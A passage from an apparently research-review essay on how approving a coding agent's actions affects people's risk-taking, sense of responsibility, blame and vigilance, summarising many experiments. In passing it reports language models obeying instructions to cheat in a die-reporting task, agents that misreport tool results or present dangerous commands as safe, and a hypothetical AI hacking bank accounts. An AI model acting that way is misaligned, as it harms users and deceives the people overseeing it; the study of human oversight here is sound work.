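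€0.20 × k × (64 − k) / 64

which is highest at 32 cards, where it comes to €3.20.

Participants played two rounds online, and about half could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bagnari de Seabra had instructed it to ask about their attitude to risk and then give advice based on expected utility. The analysis included 138 people. Those without the chatbot turned over an average of 26.2 cards in the first round and 23.4 in the second, while those with it turned over 28.0 and 28.4. The overall effect of the chatbot was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), but the second-round difference of about five cards was.

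More people with the chatbot chose exactly 32 cards, the choice with the highest expected earnings. In the second round, 25% of them did, compared with 5% of those without it. The chatbot also seems to have stopped people from overreacting to bad luck. Among people who had won nothing in the first round, only those without the chatbot became more cautious in the second.

Bagnari de Seabra expected people to take more risk with the chatbot because they would share responsibility with it. The researcher tried to test this with a short questionnaire about how much control people think they have over their lives, but its four questions hardly measured the same thing (their reliability was 0.28, and researchers usually want at least 0.70). A simpler explanation is that the chatbot gave good advice, since most people without it turned over too few cards to maximise their expected earnings.

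The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Bagnari de Seabra treated choices of more than 52 cards as outliers and excluded the people who made them. This removed six people from the group without the chatbot and only one from the group with it, which made the group without the chatbot look more cautious. Judging by the averages before and after the exclusion, keeping everyone would have reduced the difference across both rounds from 3.4 cards to about 2.

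In other experiments that Bagnari de Seabra reviews, the effect of AI advice on risk-taking depended on whether people agreed with the advice and how reliable the AI was. Folomeeva and colleagues gave people stock-trading recommendations from either an AI or an "expert trader". People risked more on the AI's recommendations, but only when they agreed with them. Elder and colleagues had people bet on basketball games with an AI's help and found more risk-seeking with an unreliable AI than with a reliable one. Chen and Zhang's third experiment found the opposite, but there the more reliable system made it safe to go further.

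### Encouragement from a robot

A machine can also put social pressure on people. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, assigned 180 psychology students to play the balloon task alone, beside a silent humanoid robot or beside one that urged them to keep pumping. In the third group, the robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student banked the money before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst.

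Students with the encouraging robot typically pumped 1.23 times as much as those who played alone, and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made no difference, so a robot's presence alone did not increase risk-taking. The encouraged students also earned 1.20 times as much. Most people stop too early in the standard balloon task, so the robot's encouragement was good advice on average.

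However, the robot's encouragement may have made students less responsive to losses. After a burst, students who played alone pumped less, with a median of 0.81 times their previous number of pumps. Those with the encouraging robot showed no reliable change. If an agent reassures its user after something goes wrong, the user might likewise keep approving actions as before.

*Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested 172 students who played alone, with an encouraging robot, or with a robot that discouraged them with remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". This time, encouragement had no significant effect, which casts doubt on how well it works. However, the students were playing for raffle tickets instead of cash, which may have made them less eager to go further when the robot encouraged them. Students who were discouraged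 pumped about 37% fewer times, burst fewer balloons and earned less.

Gummerum and colleagues cite a similar result from Di Dio and colleagues, who used human and robot characters on a screen. Discouragement made people more cautious, and encouragement had no effect. But physical contact may strengthen encouragement. In *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2022), people took more risk when a small robot's encouragement was combined with touch.

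A robot's comments could change how much risk people take without changing how much control they feel. Someone who pumps each balloon by hand has full control over it but can still give in to a robot that asks why they stopped. If an agent's message stresses how much time an approval would save, any effect on the approver could also occur without a change in felt control. The stronger results for discouragement suggest that a well-placed caution might influence approvers more than encouragement to continue.

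### Machines that seem to offer protection

People may also take more risk because they think a machine has made them safer or more capable. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, tested this with a device that did nothing. They fitted participants with a cap of electrodes and told them an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to improve their thinking. In another part of the experiment, they told the same people the device was off.

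Participants played a card game in which most cards won points, but one or three cards lost many more points. They saw all the cards for one second. The program then turned the cards over and shuffled them too quickly for anyone to follow. The device supposedly helped people keep track of the losing cards. Before playing, the 27 people in the analysis expected to score an average of 480 points with the device and 347 without it.

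Despite these expectations, people did not reliably turn over more cards when they thought the device was on. Only those who expected a larger improvement in their score took more risk with it. A press release from HIIT, a Finnish research institute for information technology, quotes one of the researchers making a stronger claim, that people take more risks when they believe such technologies have enhanced them. But only one participant said afterward that they had not believed in the device, and belief alone did not reliably increase risk-taking across participants.

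Those who did turn over more cards may have thought that the device helped them avoid the losing cards, rather than felt any bolder. Each card would then have seemed less dangerous, which in the approval model means a lower *p*, the chance of harm as the person sees it. Because the device gave them no real protection, they would have been taking a risk that they had not recognised.

Driving studies provide the main evidence that automation itself can lead to more dangerous behaviour. Chen and Zhang say that a high level of assistance can make drivers overconfident and increase risky driving. They cite Navarro and colleagues, and Brandenburg and Skottke, who measured speed and distance from the car ahead in a driving simulator. Chen and Zhang also describe two possible explanations from other studies. Ebadi and colleagues suggest that automation leaves drivers with less to do, so they become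 less aware of their surroundings and see less danger. Miller and Boyle found that drivers with a lane-keeping system may take more risk to offset the added safety. Drivers don't notice the risk in the first explanation and deliberately trade safety for some other benefit in the second. Neither explanation depends on a reduced sense of agency.

### How the machine's role changes the result

These machines affected different parts of the decision, which explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. When a computer inflated the balloon, people had to decide when to stop an action they weren't performing. A warning changed the actual odds, a chatbot changed what people thought was the best choice, and a robot gave them a social reason to continue. The sham device, and perhaps the driving systems, made the danger seem smaller than it was.

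A coding agent can do several of these things at once:

| What the machine did | Effect on risk-taking | A similar feature of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acted until the person stopped it | Less | Running commands while the user watches |
| Gave informative warnings | More pumps, but no significant increase in bursts | Flagging dangerous commands |
| Recommended a choice | Moved people towards the best-paying choice | Explaining why a command is a good idea |
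| Encouraged people to continue | More in some experiments, no change in others | Urging the user to approve |
| Seemed to offer protection | More among people who expected a large benefit | Claiming that a command is safe |

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder and says it has checked that nobody needs the files. The approver did not choose the command and may feel little control over it. The balloon experiments suggest that this would make them slightly more cautious. But the agent's assurance could convince them that deletion is safe, just as some card players seem to have believed that the sham device let them avoid a loss. If they approve, an observer might attribute the approval to their lack of control, even though they would have refused the same command without the assurance.

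An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing everyone the same command and varying only whether the approver had written it and whether the agent claimed to have checked it. If the claim raised approvals and authorship made little difference, changing what agents tell people about safety would do more good than trying to make approvers feel more in control.

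## Experiments on responsibility when a machine acts for someone

Delegation would most plausibly make approvers take more risks by making them feel less responsible for losses, which corresponds to a lower *w* in the approval model. For this to happen, working through a machine has to make people feel less responsible, and feeling less responsible has to make them take more risks. Experiments support the first step for some arrangements of people and machines but not for others. There is little direct evidence for the second.

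### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people can be much more dishonest when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

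In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the person did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
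| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that the dial lets them profit from false reports without stating one. But the 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the "maximize accuracy" end as honest. Someone who chose a setting at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest.

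The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss. People who wrote rules had to specify every false report, so they could not leave the cheating implicit in a vague instruction, and the researchers had not expected them to cheat more. They may have felt less responsible because the program did the reporting, or they may have found it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie repeatedly. The study cannot establish which explanation is right, because the researchers' questions about moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

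Cheating in this task also carried no risk, because a false report was certain to earn more money and the rules set no penalty for it. The results therefore cannot show that people who delegate will accept a higher chance of loss. They suggest that people are more willing to let something wrong happen when they don't have to specify it. A developer who tells an agent to get the tests passing, without asking how, is in that position. A permission prompt should work against this tendency, since it shows the developer the exact command before it runs.

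People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction separately. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

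The recipients of these instructions differed far more. When an instruction asked for full cheating, the language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying earned them money. Like these people, an approver receives a proposal from someone else and can turn it down.

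### One action left to choose

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* was more like the approver's job. Its 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. An AI system had left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

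People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Having six actions instead of two did not significantly change how responsible people felt, so the effect came from having any choice at all.

An approver can accept or reject the one command an AI agent proposes. Rejecting it usually leaves the files as they were, so the approver has two workable options, which were enough to keep people feeling responsible in the drone experiment. Rejecting everything in that experiment, by contrast, could not get the drone out of trouble. Approving a command is more like having a single option when refusing seems pointless, for example when a developer has a deadline and no idea how else to do the job. A prompt that offered a real alternative, such as moving a folder to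 the trash instead of deleting it, might then make the developer feel more responsible for the choice.

The experiment does not show whether people who felt less responsible accepted more danger. In the first nine videos, the AI never greyed out the correct action, so people with only one action could not choose a dangerous one. They decided faster, but they also had fewer actions to compare. They rejected everything 22 times in about 700 decisions, while the other groups did so between 6 and 11 times. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that people who felt less responsible stopped objecting.

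### A partner that might act first

Just knowing that a machine could step in can change how much control people report. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) had people press a key to stop a growing circle. People lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but they lost the most if it turned red first. They worked alone in some blocks of trials and with "Bobby", a program shown as a smiling face, in others. Bobby stopped the circle on up to 30% of trials.

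The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, and used only trials on which the person had stopped the circle:

| | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, first experiment (1 to 100) | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Felt control, second experiment (1 to 100) | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced interval, first experiment (share of true length) | 98% | 91% |
| Reproduced interval, second experiment (share of true length) | 89% | 84% |

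People reported less control when working with Bobby than when working alone, but the interval between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour seemed shorter to them, which indicates stronger binding. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed significantly from working alone. The evidence for lower control ratings was very strong across the two experiments (a Bayes factor above 1,000), while the evidence for stronger binding was modest (a Bayes factor of 3).

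Le and colleagues interpret the ratings as a conscious judgement of responsibility, and the binding as a sign that people keep closer track of their own actions when a partner could also act. Both interpretations go beyond the measurements, because participants rated their control, not their responsibility, and the researchers inferred the tracking from time estimates alone. Still, the opposite results for ratings and binding are evidence against the idea that a machine partner simply makes people feel detached from what they do.

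The task also involved a form of risk-taking, because waiting longer saved points but made the circle more likely to turn red. However, the paper reports only how often people acted, which would have fallen anyway because Bobby sometimes acted first. How long people waited would have been more informative.

How people perceive the machine may also matter. Le and colleagues describe experiments by Ciardo and colleagues in which people had to stop a balloon before it burst. Participants reported feeling less control when a robot could also stop the balloon, but not when a mechanical pump could. If a machine reduces people's sense of control only when they see it as acting on intentions, an AI agent that explains its plans in fluent English could well have this effect.

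### Giving orders and passing them on

Responsibility can also shift when one person decides and another carries out the decision. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a real, painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander gave the orders and also earned €0.05 for each shock.

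In the first experiment, people rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose and acted for themselves, 82% when they gave orders, and 41% when they followed them. Yet their binding was no stronger when they gave orders than when they only watched. Didion and colleagues found the same split between judgement and feeling in people who instructed a computer.

Having someone else press the key did not consistently lead people to choose more shocks. In the first experiment, they chose 31.6 shocks out of 60 as commanders and 29.2 when acting for themselves. In the second, where commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, they chose fewer shocks as commanders (31.3) than when acting for themselves (36.3).

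Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, replaced the person who carried out the orders with a robot in some conditions. The robot was a mechanical device that pressed whichever button the commander had ordered. In another condition, participants were intermediaries, who received an order from the experimenter and passed it on to a human. Average ratings of responsibility were as follows:

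| Participant's role | First study (38 people) | Second study (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commanded a human | 81% | 76% |
| Passed an order on to a human | 56% | 56% |

People who commanded a robot felt at least as responsible as people who commanded a human, and in the second study they felt more responsible. A brain response to the victim's shocks was also larger when the robot delivered them. Neither study found that people ordered more shocks through the robot. In the first, people ordered an average of 24.1 shocks out of 60 through the robot and 24.3 through a human. The responsibility results agree with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people took more responsibility for mistakes made with an AI than for mistakes made with a human colleague.

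However, the robot never suggested anything, whereas an AI agent proposes an action and a person approves it. That makes the approver partly a commander and partly an intermediary. Approvers may feel as responsible as the people who commanded the robot if they see the agent as a tool, but their sense of responsibility may be closer to 56% if they think the agent has made the decision and they are only passing it along.

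In each study, ten intermediaries refused to pass on at least some orders to give a shock. The experimenter's orders largely determined how many shocks the others sent, so it is impossible to tell whether feeling less responsible made them more willing to do harm. These experiments did not measure risk-taking either, because the harm and the gain from a shock were both certain, as they were for a false die report.

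### From less responsibility to more risk

Economists have studied how responsibility affects risk-taking by comparing the risks people take for themselves with those they take when someone else is affected. In Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf's *Social responsibility promotes conservative risk behavior* (2015), people chose more cautiously when their choices determined a passive second person's payoff as well as their own. If being responsible for someone makes people more cautious, feeling less responsible might lead them to take more risks.

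That inference is weaker than it sounds, because Bolton and colleagues changed who would bear the loss, whereas using an agent changes who does the work. A command that wipes a client's files harms the same client whether a developer typed it or approved it.

The broader literature also shows no general tendency towards caution. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others. The differences in particular areas pointed in opposite directions:

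| Kind of decision | Risk taken for others, compared with oneself |
|---|---|
| Personal relationships | More |
| Medical treatment | Less |
| Money, with only gains possible | More |
| Money, with only losses possible | Less |

Checking a command always takes time, while approving it unread carries a small chance of a much larger loss. This choice is most like the last row of the table, where people were more careful with other people's money than with their own. On this evidence, a developer who thinks of the possible damage as their employer's loss would not necessarily check less. But the comparison is imperfect, because the developer uses their own time to protect the employer's files, while in these studies one person usually bore the outcome of either choice.

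The best evidence for the second step is an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, which Batteux and colleagues describe. People took more risk with someone else's money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable for their decisions. Because the experiment varied accountability itself, the result supports the idea that people who don't expect to answer for a loss give it less weight. Batteux and colleagues found too few experiments of this kind to test the effect of accountability across the literature, but they cite evidence that doctors choose more cautiously for patients than for themselves because they fear the legal consequences.

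Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people were more cautious with others' gains than with their own when they learned about the gambles from experience, but the difference disappeared when they also saw a description of the odds. Approvers learn how reliable an agent is mostly from experience, so there is some reason to expect them to be more cautious when they approve actions on someone else's behalf. But the result is the opposite of the average effect for financial gains in Batteux and colleagues' analysis, and an effect that changes direction so easily is a poor basis for predicting what approvers will do.

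### Who gets the blame

Approvers may care less about how responsible they feel than about who will get the blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts for money, and rate the user and the AI from 0 to 100. The stories differed in how much the AI had decided for itself:

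| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user told it only to make money | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Observers blamed the user most when the AI had little autonomy, and the AI most when it had chosen the method. In a later version, adding a developer who had not tested the system's security lowered the ratings of the user further.

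A coding agent normally chooses the method, so its user would fall in the second row. But the user in that story never saw the plan, while an approver has seen the command and allowed it, so observers might judge an approver more like the user who asked for the hacking. Carro and Lagnado did not test this. The judgment would probably depend a lot on whether the approval prompt made the danger obvious, since it is easier to forgive someone for allowing "python3 setup.py" than a command that plainly deletes a database.

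If people are blamed less when a machine acts for them, someone could delegate to a machine to escape blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people solve logic puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. The substitute was another person for some participants and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The people whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay.

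After a wrong answer, decision-makers received an average reward of €0.85 if the answer was their own and €1.30 if it was the algorithm's. When the substitute was a human, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83, which did not differ significantly. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines. This conclusion is uncertain because they compared rewards within each group and did not report testing whether the gap was larger with the algorithm than with the human substitute.

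More importantly for approvers, people did not take advantage of this leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, which was not a significant difference. People mainly delegated when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves. They may not have realised that others would judge them less harshly, which regular users of agents could learn over time.

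### A game in which delegation reduced the danger

Delegation can also make a group safer. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

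A player who gives 2 units every round contributes a fair share and keeps 20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing is betting that the others will make up the difference. That player keeps 40 if they do, but can expect only 0.1 × 40 = 4 if the group fails.

Eight of the 12 groups in which people played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 in which people chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them and 7 of the 8 in which they set up a program themselves. The groups using programs did better, which is the opposite of what one would expect if acting through a machine made people careless about a shared loss. But there were few groups, and two more successes among the 12 that played for themselves would have nearly closed the gap.

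Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation worked as a commitment, because people had to choose a plan before the game began and could not abandon it later out of greed or the fear that others would let them down. Other groups mixed three programs with three people who still decided round by round. Of these 16 mixed groups, 11 reached the target, about the same share as in the all-human groups. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

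Someone who approves commands one at a time is like the people in the mixed groups, because they make a new decision at every prompt and can grow impatient. A developer who decides before starting that the agent may never delete anything outside the project folder is closer to the people who chose a program in advance. Most of the people who chose a program said they would rather play for themselves next time.

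## What happens to checking when errors are rare and hard to predict

For most of the machines in these experiments, the experimenters fixed the failure rate in advance. Chen and Zhang even told people the chance of a warning before each balloon. A coding agent's mistakes are rarer and harder to foresee, and a developer may approve hundreds of harmless actions before one goes wrong. That record could make approvers feel more in control. There is much better evidence that it could also make them check less, for reasons unrelated to their sense of control.

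### Errors without a fixed rate

Developers build AI agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent may call a real tool with the wrong settings, or misreport what the tool returned, and then build later steps on the mistake. The agent's account of its own work can also be misleading.

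An agent's error rate depends on the task. One that edits text almost perfectly may be poor at judging which folders are safe to delete. Its developer may also replace the model, and the new one may fail where the old one didn't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) fixed an AI's accuracy at 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the task, but acknowledge that the accuracy of real systems varies with context.

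### Why a long run of successes could restore felt control

According to the comparator model, people feel in control when what happens matches what they predicted. New users of an agent have little basis for predicting what it will do. After 300 approvals without harm, they confidently expect the next command to work, and it nearly always does. Under both this model and the goal-based account, felt control could therefore rise over a long run of successes.

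If a sense of control also increases risk-taking, as most of the gambling experiments suggest, approvers would become more willing to take risks because their sense of control is high. The usual worry is that a reduced sense of control has this effect. Approvers' sense of control would be highest just before one of the agent's rare errors and would drop just after it.

This inference needs testing, and one result counts against it. In the joystick experiment, people with full automation saw the cursor track the bar almost perfectly, yet they felt little control. However, they could compare the cursor with their own hand movements, whereas an approver has no command of their own to compare with the agent's. A predictable agent might also make people bolder without changing how much control they feel, since Imaizumi found that predictability may matter more than felt control for risk-taking.

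### What 300 harmless actions can establish

Suppose that each action has the same chance *q* of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is then

(1 − q)ⁿ

An agent that does harm in 1% of its actions has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without harm. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record of 300 actions is therefore only just compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

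The approver's best estimate is lower. If they began by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives an expected rate after *n* harmless actions of

1 / (n + 2)

which is about 0.33% after 300 actions.

| Harmless actions in a row | Highest error rate still compatible (95% bound) | Expected error rate (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
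| 100 | 3.0% | 0.98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |

In the earlier example, approving a command unread was worthwhile if the chance of harm was below 0.5%. The expected rate falls below that threshold after 199 harmless actions, but the 95% bound does so only after about 600. Between those two points, an approver who goes by the expected rate will stop reading, even though the record is still consistent with a rate high enough to justify reading. Someone who initially expected less harm from the agent would stop even sooner.

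A small risk also accumulates. If one action in 1,000 does harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in 500 approvals is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Skipping the checks can still be reasonable. If reading a command takes a minute, reading all 500 takes 500 minutes, while the expected loss from skipping them is about 100 minutes if each accident takes 199 minutes to repair. But if an accident would take 10,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 5,000 minutes, and reading everything is clearly better, provided that reading exposes the danger.

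The weakest part of this calculation is that it assumes every action has the same error rate. Suppose 290 of the 300 actions were edits and only 10 were deletions. Those 10 may be the only relevant record for the next deletion, and they are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. If the model is replaced, even that record may no longer apply.

Unnoticed errors also make an agent's record look better than it is. An approver who notices only 40% of the agent's errors could see 300 apparently harmless actions even if the agent's error rate is about 2.5%.

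### How people learn an AI's accuracy

Real approvers don't calculate like this. Biswas and colleagues measured how far people depart from Bayes' rule. Their 240 participants worked through 30 questions with an AI, ten each on grammar, travel planning and pictures. They chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. After each question, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

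Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule required:

change = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far, and *n₀* measures how firmly the person held their starting belief. Someone who starts at 50% with an *n₀* of 2 and sees the AI get its first answer right should move up by 0.5/3, to about 67%. On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as they should have, which would take this person to 59%.

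The researchers worked out *n₀* from what people said they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. In effect, people's beliefs shifted about half as much as their answers implied they would. Some of this gap could be a measurement problem, because careless answers to the hypothetical questions would also make people appear to learn too slowly.

Approvers who learn slowly would take longer to stop reading when they see no errors, but they would also take longer to start again after an error. It is uncertain how closely the figure of one half applies to agents, because people in this experiment saw at least one wrong answer in every ten.

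Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, which seems too strict, because success at one task is some evidence of general competence. The danger is that approvers will infer too much from it, for example by concluding from 290 good edits that a deletion is safe.

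People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer. A growing belief that the agent is reliable can therefore reduce checking by lowering *p*, even if people feel just as much in control.

### Complacency with reliable machines

Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of a machine that people have come to rely on. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people tracked a target and managed fuel in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine caught either a constant share of the malfunctions or a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes.

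After about 20 minutes in the simulation, people were much worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it switched. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. This suggests that complacency is mainly a danger for developers who do other work while the agent runs. An agent's uneven performance could keep approvers alert only if they could see it, and a long run of harmless actions looks constant.

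Later experiments made failures much rarer. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people monitored a simulated aviation display while flying manually, and one of the two studies included a single automation failure in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience. People who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, though trust may not have been the cause.

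In Sibley, Devlin and colleagues' *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Of the participants, 34% caught the miss and 67% caught the false alarm. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues found a similar difference in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), an experiment with 96 people and displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. People overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures under a heavy workload.

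People notice a false alarm because it gives them something to react to. They get no such signal when an alarm fails to go off when it should, or when an agent presents a dangerous command as routine.

Sibley and colleagues also found that people's trust in the automation fell if they detected its failures and rose if they did not. To someone who noticed no failures, the automation appeared to work perfectly for 40 minutes. An approver who overlooks an agent's mistakes could likewise come to trust it more, and then check even less.

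The evidence is mixed on whether mind wandering explains weaker checking when errors are rare. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the prediction that people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, and found no such relationship. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed one.

Trust and the demands of a second task could produce all of these results, even in someone who feels fully in control.

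### Dangers that seldom appear

People also overlook rare things when no machine is involved. Most research on this uses visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in a simulated baggage search. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

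Searchers could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well a person can tell the two apart, and the criterion, *c*′, measures how much evidence they demand. (The prime distinguishes this *c*′ from the chance of checking in the approval model.) If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

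share of targets reported = Φ(d′/2 − c′)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c′)

A person with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 0 reports 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless images. If their criterion rises to 1, they report only 50% of targets, but false alarms fall to 2%. They can still distinguish targets from harmless images as well as before, but they are more reluctant to say "danger".

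In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that reluctance to report a target explains most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting one) was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average may be lower.

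Because nearly every image is harmless, a higher criterion, which means needing stronger evidence before flagging an image, makes sense for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, but less sense for an approver who loses 199 minutes if they miss a dangerous command and takes only one minute to recheck a safe command.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on a search experiment with 60 people in which targets appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. The two explanations are hard to fully reconcile. Suppose the person with a *d′* of 2 daydreams through half of the images and always answers "no target" to those. They will report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, which looks like a higher criterion, but their measured sensitivity will also fall from 2 to about 1.2. Caruso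 and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity.

The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. An approver gets similar feedback each time a command runs and nothing bad happens. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare. An approver who never learned what the commands did might therefore become more suspicious.

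People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to fix. Researchers in one project tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. A company could try the same by occasionally showing approvers fake dangerous commands, but this would lead to more needless refusals.

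### Errors that look like competent work

A visual search target is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but an agent's error may be much less obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automated checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

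Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had not simply stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks, but what they did was often no use:

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
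| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (and 2 more by other routes) |

One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In the approval model's terms, people made 92% of the checks, but only 43% of those checks led to a fix, so reminding these people to check would have done little good.

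Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference. People can therefore miss errors because they lack knowledge, whether or not they feel in control. Defects were common in this study, with some kind of defect in two-thirds of the tasks. If people miss more defects when they are rare, developers who seldom encounter them may do worse than these participants.

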